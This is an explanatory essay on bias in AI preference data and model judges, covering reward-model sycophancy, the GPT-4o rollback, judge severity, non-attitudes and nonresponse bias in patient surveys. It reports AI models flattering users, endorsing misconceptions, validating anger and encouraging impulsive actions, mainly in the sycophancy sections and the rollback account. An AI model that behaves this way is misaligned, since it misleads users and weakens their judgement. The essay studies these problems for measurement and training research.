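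Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used in training Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the correction gave no explanation, while the sycophantic response was the one that another reward model had scored highest among 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the sycophantic response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

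Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the sycophantic responses, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. Their choices therefore show how well outsiders recognise a persuasive falsehood, not how much people like to hear their own views repeated.

Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses reduced two kinds of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model increased some kinds, including repeating mistakes. When the reward model chose among 4,096 responses from a model told to be sycophantic, its choices still endorsed about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. Choosing a truthful response whenever one was available would have reduced this to about 25%.

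### Three preference datasets

A response should agree with a user who is right. That agreement is not sycophantic, and a rater who prefers the response because of it has made no mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three sets of human preferences.

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, while Arena's visitors compared responses to their own requests. In Community Alignment, a newer dataset designed to study differences in values, annotators from five countries chose among four responses. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded examples, with each choice in Community Alignment counting as up to three pairs.

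A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled every claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types. It also rated each response's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The net gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column is calculated from the other figures and excludes pairs with equally agreeable responses.

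| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Net gap | Wins for the more agreeable response when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

When the responses differed in agreeability, raters in HH-RLHF and Arena favoured the more agreeable one equally often. HH-RLHF has the larger net gap only because fewer of its pairs were tied. Raters in Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement.

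The gap depends on the kind of claim. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but there were exceptions.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

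Arena's +23.4% gap on invalid moral claims is the study's clearest sign that people reward unjustified agreement. But it comes from one of many subgroups, and the researchers reported any with more than 100 pairs. If this subgroup is close to that minimum, chance could move the gap by about 13 percentage points either way. The preference would still be there, but its size and the contrast with HH-RLHF would be uncertain.

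Bhattacharjee and colleagues also marked each response that agreed with the user when it should have challenged them. By this measure, the net gaps were only +2.3 points in HH-RLHF, +2.0 in Arena and +0.1 in Community Alignment. They take this as evidence that human feedback does not broadly teach models to flatter.

A small gap can mean that raters hardly favour responses that agree inappropriately, or that few pairs contain exactly one such response. In 80% to 87% of pairs, both responses or neither agreed inappropriately, so the next table, calculated from the study's figures, uses only the remaining pairs.

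| Dataset | Wins for a response that alone agreed inappropriately | Wins for a response that alone challenged the user inappropriately |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

In HH-RLHF, unjustified agreement won about as often as agreement in general, so raters apparently did little to distinguish the two. This is less reassuring than it appears from the net gap of +2.3. In Arena, people penalized responses that wrongly challenged them much more consistently than they rewarded responses that wrongly agreed. A model trained on such labels could learn to avoid disagreement even if raters did not prefer flattery.

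None of these figures isolates the effect of agreement. Arena's pairs usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable response may also have been clearer or more complete. The datasets also differ in their users and topics, so Community Alignment's near-zero gap can't be attributed to its annotators alone. Arena has more users who seem unwilling to hear criticism, while Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and the user's self-image.

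Two other graders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also found positive gaps in all three datasets, ranging from +1.5% to +10.2%. But when judging which response was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two graders gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of response pairs. Random grading errors would shrink the gaps, so the real preferences may be somewhat stronger than the tables show.

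The researchers did not train a model on these human labels. We cannot tell from a small bias toward agreement in the labels how much sycophancy training would produce, though a theorem describes when training strengthens such a bias.

### Agreement written into a rubric

Labels from model judges can also reward agreement because the grading rubrics favour it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness penalised responses that challenged the user's position, and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

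For each of 20 values, the researchers trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that emphasised the value and one with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in an average of 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. The average gap between the paired models grew from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points during training, and in all 20 pairs the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often.

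The researchers selected these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can reward agreement even if no human rater prefers flattery. It does not show how often rubrics in use do so.

### People who receive flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to different answers to the same problem, which labels on existing conversations can't show. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own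 lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

People who received agreement became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their sense of being right was about 25% higher and their willingness to repair the relationship about 10% lower than in the other group.

An earlier version of the work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes two of the three experiments. In both, participants nevertheless rated the agreeing responses about 9% higher in quality. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, and they trusted it more. A developer who used these ratings as labels would have rewarded the response that left people less willing to make amends.

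On the seven-point quality scale, agreement raised ratings by 0.64 points in the imagined conflicts and by 0.46 in the real ones, where people were discussing their own lives. These results give no sign that people reward agreement more when they have a personal stake. However, the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ, and the experiments differed in several ways.

The experiments compare agreement with disagreement and include no neutral response, so they don't show whether people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. In the live experiment, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the critical version would have been unfair to them, and they would have been right to rate it low. The experiment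 with imagined conflicts is more informative because its agreeing response contradicted a consensus that the person was at fault.

Participants did not seem to notice that agreement had influenced them. Those who talked to the agreeing model described it as objective or fair about as often as those who talked to the critical one. As in the halo experiments, asking raters to explain their ratings would therefore probably not reveal the bias.

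### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company believed had gone wrong. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. On the night of 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

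During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Before the release, it had also compared the feedback and behaviour of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the old one. Both this comparison and OpenAI's automated tests gave favourable results. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

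The episode shows that users can rate a model highly even when its developer later considers its behaviour harmful. It also shows the danger of using similar ratings both to train a model and to approve it. If users reward agreement, training will make the model agree more, and this will look like an improvement in the approval test.

OpenAI's account does not show how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It did not report any figures from the user test or an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

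Users were responding to the whole update, including any real improvements, so the favourable test does not prove that they liked the flattery either. People who click a thumbs button may also differ from those who don't. User feedback after the release was one of the reasons OpenAI reversed its decision. Flattery may please people at first and irritate them with repetition, or the wider public may have included more people who disliked it. OpenAI does not say which in its account.

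### Balancing the raters

Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants from 2023 with something close to reversed survey items. They asked each assistant to comment on the same argument, once as a user who said they liked it and once as a user who said they disliked it, so any consistent difference in the feedback came from the user's opinion. All five assistants praised the argument more when the user said they liked it.

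A developer could apply the same idea to raters by first asking their opinion on a question, then showing the same two responses to people on both sides. Let *q* be the difference in quality between the responses, and *m* the weight that raters give to agreement. The log-odds of preferring the first response are q + m for raters whose view it supports and q − m for raters whose view it opposes. Averaging the two recovers *q*, just as Ware's balanced scales recover satisfaction. If the responses are equally good and *m* is 0.36, which corresponds to the 59% win rate in HH-RLHF and Arena, supporters will choose the first response 59% of the time and opponents 41%.

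This works for contested questions, where there are raters on both sides, but not for a misconception that almost everyone shares or a personal conflict in which only the user has a stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest instead that developers sort their preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, and give less weight to groups whose labels reward unjustified agreement. That requires a person or a model to decide which claims are valid.

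Outside raters have no reason to reward agreement with the user, but they may not know enough to tell when the user is wrong. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' study had no stake in the misconceptions, yet they sometimes preferred the response that endorsed them. Giving raters time and sources to check factual claims would probably help more than recruiting more raters.

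## Ceiling effects, rater severity and inconsistent ratings

Satisfaction scores can crowd at the top of a scale because most people are satisfied, even when no respondent agrees out of habit. This is called a ceiling effect. Once most answers are the highest one available, the scale can't record differences above that point.

### Near-perfect scores

In *Psychometric properties of the Press Ganey® Outpatient Medical Practice Survey*, Presson, Zhang and colleagues (2017) analysed answers from 34,503 outpatients at the University of Utah. Patients rated 24 items from "very poor" (0 points) to "very good" (100). Depending on the item, 55% to 84% of answers were "very good", and 29% of patients gave a perfect total score. In *Evaluating opportunities for improved orthopedics outpatient satisfaction*, Stephens, Rowberry and colleagues (2020) found that 44% of 5,163 new orthopaedic patients gave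 a perfect total score, so they counted only those patients as satisfied.

When many scores are crowded near the top of the scale, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. By one method of ranking the Utah surveys, a total score of 100 was at the 100th percentile and a score of 99.5 was at the 71st. Care providers who had a perfect average in at least one quarter typically moved 34 percentile points from one quarter to the next, while the others moved 9. The ceiling explains only part of this difference, because the raw scores of providers with a perfect quarter also moved about twice as much (6.5 points against 3.1). Providers rated by few patients can most easily get a perfect average and then lose it.

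An example shows how a ceiling hides a difference in quality. Suppose satisfaction has no upper limit, but the survey records everything above 100 as 100. True satisfaction averages 110 at clinic A and 120 at clinic B, and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 10 at both. If μ is the true average, the recorded average is

100 − σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where z = (μ − 100)/σ,

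φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The clinics' recorded averages are 99.2 and 99.9, so a ten-point difference has shrunk to less than one. A researcher would need between six and seven times as many patients to detect it as reliably as without the ceiling. Comparing the shares of perfect answers, 84% at A and 98% at B, works somewhat better but still takes about four times as many.

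Scores can also rise because standards fall. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers became substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. In one labour marketplace, the share of workers with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% to 85% in six years. *Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier working paper by the same researchers, attributes at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards, and some of the rest to greater satisfaction. They explain that raters do not want to harm the seller, so they leave an above-average rating. This pushes the average up, which makes an ordinary rating more damaging. Raters were candid when their feedback was private and became more generous once it was public.

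Annotators who score AI responses harm nobody with a low score, so they should feel little of this pressure. Their scores can still cluster at the top of the scale if most of the responses are good.

### Generous model judges

Model judges also give scores near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), twelve judges scored pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time and without a reference answer. On a ten-point scale, the preferred responses often averaged above 8. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8.

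When scores cluster in a narrow range, ties are more likely. The table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often three of the judges' scores agreed with GPT-4's preference between the two responses.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
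| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale reduced ties, but this helped only if the judge could tell the responses apart. The share of pairs on which Llama agreed with GPT-4 rose by 11 percentage points, and the share on which it disagreed rose by 4. For InternLM, both shares rose by about 17 points, as if it had chosen at random in each pair it no longer tied. Counting ties as correct would give InternLM a score of 86% on the five-point scale and hide its difficulty in telling responses apart.

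The scores also varied from run to run. Girrbach and colleagues asked for each score ten times at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's word choice partly random. The most stable judges gave their own most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least stable 40% to 50%. When most scores are 7, 8 or 9, a change of one point can easily reverse the order of two responses.

Both problems have a partial remedy. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and the evaluator can average the scores with these probabilities as weights:

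S = Σ k · P(k).

If a judge gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, its weighted score is 8.4. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted score is 8.1. The most likely score is 8 in both cases, so the written scores would usually tie. Weighted scores also need no random draw. For most judges, they were at least as accurate as written ten-point scores, with average gains of up to five percentage points. One judge, Prometheus, did not follow the prompt and failed entirely.

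Patient surveys have no equivalent of this remedy. A judge's probabilities can still separate two responses when the judge would score both 8, but a patient who ticks "very good" leaves no record of how much higher they would have gone.

### Severe judges and new versions

Model judges can also be harsher than humans. In the audit of student essays that also measured halo, Sunkavalli found that eleven of the twelve judges gave the Portuguese essays lower scores on average than the human reference. The judges had a detailed exam rubric and were marking students' work rather than AI responses. Either could explain why they were less generous than the judges Girrbach and colleagues studied.

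Severity is a rater's general tendency to score low or high compared with other raters. The table shows five of the audit's judges on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000.

| Judge | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

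The most lenient and most severe judges differ by 219 points, yet all twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves it unchanged. A developer who picked the judge with the highest correlation would choose Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores are 147 points too low by the human standard.

The gap between the judges does not depend on that standard. On the English essays, the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the most and least severe judges were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

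Severity matters most when a score has to pass a threshold. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from the judge Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated Nova Lite's average error from 100 essays with human scores and corrected for it. Wrongful fails fell from 56% to 10% of essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. A developer who trains only on responses above a fixed score would face the same trade-off.

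The correction left many errors because judges also disagree with people about individual essays. Across all the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays and to 160 with a hundred, so most of the benefit came from the first ten.

A new version of a judge can be more or less severe than the old one. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and replacing Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The other three changes that Sunkavalli tested moved scores by 19 to 71 points. An evaluator who switched versions halfway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in the responses. All the judges ran on one company's platform, so changes in its software may have contributed.

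These shifts clearly changed agreement with human scores in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay about the same. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the shifts, but the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

### Ratings or choices

Asking raters which of two responses is better avoids both problems. If a rater of severity *s* gives two responses the scores q₁ − s and q₂ − s, the difference is q₁ − q₂, whatever the value of *s*. Comparisons also have no top category, so a rater can always call one excellent response better than another.

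HelpSteer2 has both ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, Wang and colleagues still found a consistent preference for one response. They conclude that choices can separate responses that a five-point scale cannot.

The 45.5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because annotators could not declare a tie. Suppose three annotators see no difference and each marks one response "slightly better" at random. All three will pick the same response a quarter of the time, and the average will then show a preference. Otherwise they will split two to one, which averages to a third of a point and rounds to zero. Many pairs had four or five annotators, and the researchers kept only the three labels closest to each other. Under that rule, random choices by four annotators would produce a preference 62.5% of the time. Random choices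 by five would always produce a preference, since at least three must pick the same response. Some of the 45.5% are surely real preferences, but the figure can't show how many.

The same rule makes annotators look more reliable than they were. Agreement in the raw labels was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pairs with the widest disagreement, and to 0.88 after they also removed pairs whose labels averaged to zero.

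Wang and colleagues tested whether choices make better training data than ratings by training reward models on each kind of label for the same responses. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A standard Bradley–Terry model trained on the choices scored 91.5, or 92.7 when stronger preferences counted for more. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted choices gave 93.7. These small differences give no evidence that choices alone are better than ratings. The same annotators had rated both responses in a pair, which would have limited the harm from differences in severity.

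Choices also lose information about absolute quality, since a pair of useless responses can get the same label as a pair of excellent ones. HelpSteer2 let annotators mark a pair as having no valid response, which identifies the worst pairs but doesn't distinguish adequate pairs from excellent ones.

Excluding ties makes sense if a tie is the easiest answer for someone who has not read closely, but it also requires annotators to invent a preference when they have read both responses and see no difference. If they choose at random, this does little harm because the invented preferences cancel out over many labels and resemble recorded ties. If they choose the longer response or the one they read last, each forced choice adds a little bias.

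### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse argued that much of the American public lacked settled views on the issues that politicians debated. Opinions on different domestic issues had an average correlation of 0.53 among candidates for Congress and 0.23 among the general public.

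Stronger evidence came from interviewing the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many changed sides from one interview to the next, and Converse proposed that the public consisted of people with firm opinions and people who answered at random. If a share *k* have firm opinions on a question with two sides, the share who give the same answer twice is

k + (1 − k)/2.

Random answers match half the time, so if 70% of people repeat their answer, only 40% have a firm opinion. Under this model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews must have been guessing, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. When Converse tested this, answers to one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, fitted well, but answers to others fitted less well.

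Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. Others attribute the instability to vague questions, which can draw different answers from someone whose opinion has not changed, or to conflicting considerations. People may hold several of these and answer from whichever comes to mind, so their answers vary but still reflect what they think.

Purely random answers would weaken the signal in preference labels without reversing it. Suppose 40% of raters guess, and the rest prefer the better response 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. The better response then wins 64% of the labels, and a reward model learns a difference of only 0.57. Collecting more labels makes this estimate more precise but does not restore the original difference. Ghafouri and colleagues claim to have found a more serious problem, which is that unstable raters also lean in one direction.

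### Looking for unstable annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one annotator had scored the same or similar content more than once. Their first dataset was PRISM, in which people scored AI responses. They found nearly identical prompts using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. In 136 of 683 pairs, the annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

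Different scores do not always mean that an annotator was inconsistent. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the responses were also identical in only 65. Where the responses differed, the annotator may have liked one better. Of the 65 pairs, 44 also had responses from the same model, making them exact repeats.

In the most striking case, an annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could not imagine a real preference that would explain the change. They classified another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings of the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

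These counts cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because every case was selected for having different scores. The classification is also partly circular, because all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings, count as non-attitudes only because the researchers assumed that nobody has real preferences about greetings. An annotator scoring a greeting might instead have been comparing it with other replies they saw at the time.

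In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 for a question about the weather to 100 for a request for help with child trafficking. No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues again used embeddings to find similar prompts, which gave them seven pairs. They judged three of these pairs equivalent in meaning, and on those three, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

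One of the three pairs consisted of reworded versions of a question about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. One annotator rated the two versions 100 and 0. But the average ratings also differed (80 and 65), so many annotators apparently thought one version was worse, and only a single researcher had judged them equivalent. The pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of instability, because its averages were almost the same (48 and 49), yet 22% of annotators gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart.

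### What the 18.6% measures

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. They measured consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than with repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, and the researchers compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme to how much they varied in random sets of the same size. They counted annotators above the median on this measure as inconsistent.

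A careful rater's scores can also vary widely. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts at different levels of harm on the same subject, so someone who gives a mild question about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 may be consistent.

The less variable half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable raters tend to be lenient. A ceiling effect could also contribute to this pattern. A strict rater's scores on a serious theme cluster near 100, where they have little room to vary, while a lenient rater's scores are spread over the middle of the scale. Comparing each theme with the rater's other scores removes only part of this effect. Strictness can also reflect experience and values. Li and colleagues found that people who had encountered more toxicity online gave higher ratings, and that more educated people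 gave lower ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the less variable half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the more variable half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure apparently adds the two, so removing the supposedly inconsistent annotators changed only 11% of the verdicts.

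Even this smaller figure has no baseline, because Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts would change if they kept a random half of the annotators. Some would, since Li and colleagues aimed to have 64% of their prompts in the middle of the harm range, where a few ratings can change the majority verdict.

### Would a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that statisticians already know how to handle unreliable raters. A Bradley–Terry model can, for example, include a reliability term *a* for each rater:

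P(response 1 preferred) = σ(a(r₁ − r₂)).

A rater who always guesses has an *a* of zero and no influence on the scores. For ratings, a severity term like the one in Sunkavalli's audit can correct for raters who are generally lenient.

They answer that developers should treat different kinds of unstable response differently: discard non-attitudes, ask a clearer question when the wording shapes the response, repair confusing tasks, and keep real disagreements. They add that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction. This second point is weak for raters who are always lenient, because a severity term corrects for that.

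A rater who often disagrees with the majority may be guessing or may hold a firm minority view. Telling the two apart requires asking the rater the same questions more than once. Most preference datasets contain few or no repeated questions, so even a better model would usually lack the information it needs.

To check consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They did not test whether acting on the results would improve a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in inconsistency, so they found no simple way to screen annotators in advance. Inconsistency depended more on the theme than on the annotator, which suggests that replacing confusing or trivial items may help more than removing annotators.

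### Asking a model judge again

Repeating a question is easier with a model judge than with a person. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for the same pair. The instability was concentrated in a few pairs. The rate for the median pair was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but about a quarter of the pairs exceeded 20%.

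Some of these changes were probably order effects, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between trials. A judge that always picked the first response would split its verdicts about evenly without being random. At a temperature of 0, which should remove almost all randomness from a model's choice of words, the average rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but one pair still had a rate of 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to technical variation in OpenAI's service, though order effects may also explain some of it.

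The judges also scored each response separately, 50 times, on a ten-point scale. The average scores of the two responses in a pair typically differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, although the judges often picked a clear winner when comparing them. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison exaggerates differences that barely exist. But the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the scale's ceiling could have hidden real differences that the comparison revealed. Without human judgments of the same pairs, we can't tell which explanation is right.

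These results can't show whether people or models are less consistent. Yagubyan counted changed verdicts on identical pairs, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues counted large gaps between scores, mostly for similar prompts. Yagubyan also chose closely matched responses, and any judge would change verdicts on those more often than usual.

Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts reduces the randomness. A single verdict matched the judge's 50-trial majority 87% of the time, and the majority of eleven verdicts matched it 95% of the time. But changing the wording of the prompt reversed the majority in 5 of 20 cases.

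Asking a judge to score the same item repeatedly reveals its usual answer, but that answer may be wrong. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the twelve judges needed one score per essay to reach the chosen standard of reliability, and the other three needed two. However, on three of the four English essay sets, even the most accurate judge came no closer to the human scores than the two trained raters came to each other.

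## Nonresponse and self-selected feedback

Nonresponse bias is the error that occurs when people who answer differ from those who do not. Asking the same people again makes their average more precise but gives no information about people who never answer. This bias is a particular risk with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in AI products, because very few users click them.

### When missing answers cause bias

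Suppose each person has a rating *y* that they would give if they answered, and a probability *p* of answering. In a large survey,

respondents' mean − population mean = Cov(p, y)/p̄,

where p̄ is the average probability of answering. The covariance, Cov(p, y), is positive if people with higher ratings are more likely to answer, negative if they are less likely, and zero if the two are unrelated. The formula holds because each person counts towards the respondents' mean in proportion to *p*. That mean is therefore E[py]/p̄, where E is the average over everyone. Subtracting the population mean, E[y], leaves (E[py] − p̄E[y])/p̄, and the numerator is the covariance.

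Suppose 80% of an AI product's 10,000 conversations satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 80 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, so only 57% of the feedback is positive. The covariance between satisfaction and the probability of clicking is −0.0032, and the average probability of clicking is 0.014. Dividing the covariance by the average probability gives −0.23, which is the drop from 80% to 57%.

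If the click rates rose tenfold, to 10% and 30%, the feedback would still be 57% positive. If both groups clicked 1% of the time, it would be about 80% positive, even though fewer people had answered. A survey with a low response rate therefore isn't necessarily biased, and raising the rate doesn't remove bias if the same groups remain over-represented.

In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compared 59 studies that had information about nonrespondents, such as administrative records. Response rates were poor predictors of the size of nonresponse bias, which varied widely between questions in the same survey. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) also describes nonresponse rates as poor indicators of nonresponse error.

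A low response rate leaves more room for bias. With 140 ratings from 10,000 conversations and no assumptions about the other users, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.4%. If 90% of users had answered, the range would be only ten percentage points wide.

### How HCAHPS adjusts hospital scores

Scores on HCAHPS, the US survey of hospital patients, accounted for 25% of the incentive payments to hospitals in one federal programme in 2022, according to *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*. Response rates have been falling for years and are generally lower among Black, Hispanic and younger adults. If these patients also rate their care differently, two equally good hospitals could get different scores.

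The way a hospital contacts its patients, called the survey mode, can also affect its score, because it may change who answers and what they say. Hospitals choose their own mode, so comparing mail hospitals with phone hospitals would confuse the effect of the mode with the quality of care. HCAHPS separated the two in a 2006 experiment that randomly assigned equal numbers of patients within each hospital to four modes. Hospitals now choose among six modes, some of which start with a web survey, and the adjustments still come from a randomised experiment. *Technical Notes for HCAHPS Star Ratings* (2026), from CMS, the US agency that runs the survey, gives the example of an invented hospital that averages 3.4 out of 4 for cleanliness. The mode adjustment adds 0.468, and the adjustment for its mix of patients subtracts 0.038.

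HCAHPS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) gives the formula for this second step:

y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + … + a₂₁(h₂₁ − m₂₁).

Here *y* is the hospital's score after the mode adjustment. Each *h* is the hospital's average on one patient characteristic, such as age or education, and each *m* is the national average. Each *a* offsets the tendency of patients with that characteristic to answer more or less favourably.

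For example, the share of patients who give a hospital a top overall rating falls by 5.12 percentage points for each step down a five-level scale of self-rated health. Adjustment therefore adds 2.56 points to the score of a hospital whose patients average half a level worse than the national figure. The share giving top ratings is 13.27 points higher among patients who speak Spanish at home than among English speakers. If the share of Spanish speakers at a hospital is 20 percentage points above the national average, adjustment lowers its score by 2.65 points.

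One of the adjusters is how late a patient answered. HCAHPS ranks each month's completed surveys by the number of days since discharge and divides the rank by the number of patients sampled. Patients who answer later are less positive, and a ten-point increase in this measure lowers the chance of a top overall rating by 1.6 percentage points. A hospital that persuades more patients to answer will collect more of these late, less favourable surveys, and the adjustment keeps them from lowering its score.

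The adjustment makes hospitals comparable but does not estimate what all patients think. The national averages describe people who completed the survey, of whom 44% were 75 or older. If dissatisfied patients everywhere throw the survey away, every hospital's score will be too high, although the ranking may still be right. The ranking will be wrong if how often they do this varies between hospitals in ways the patient characteristics do not capture.

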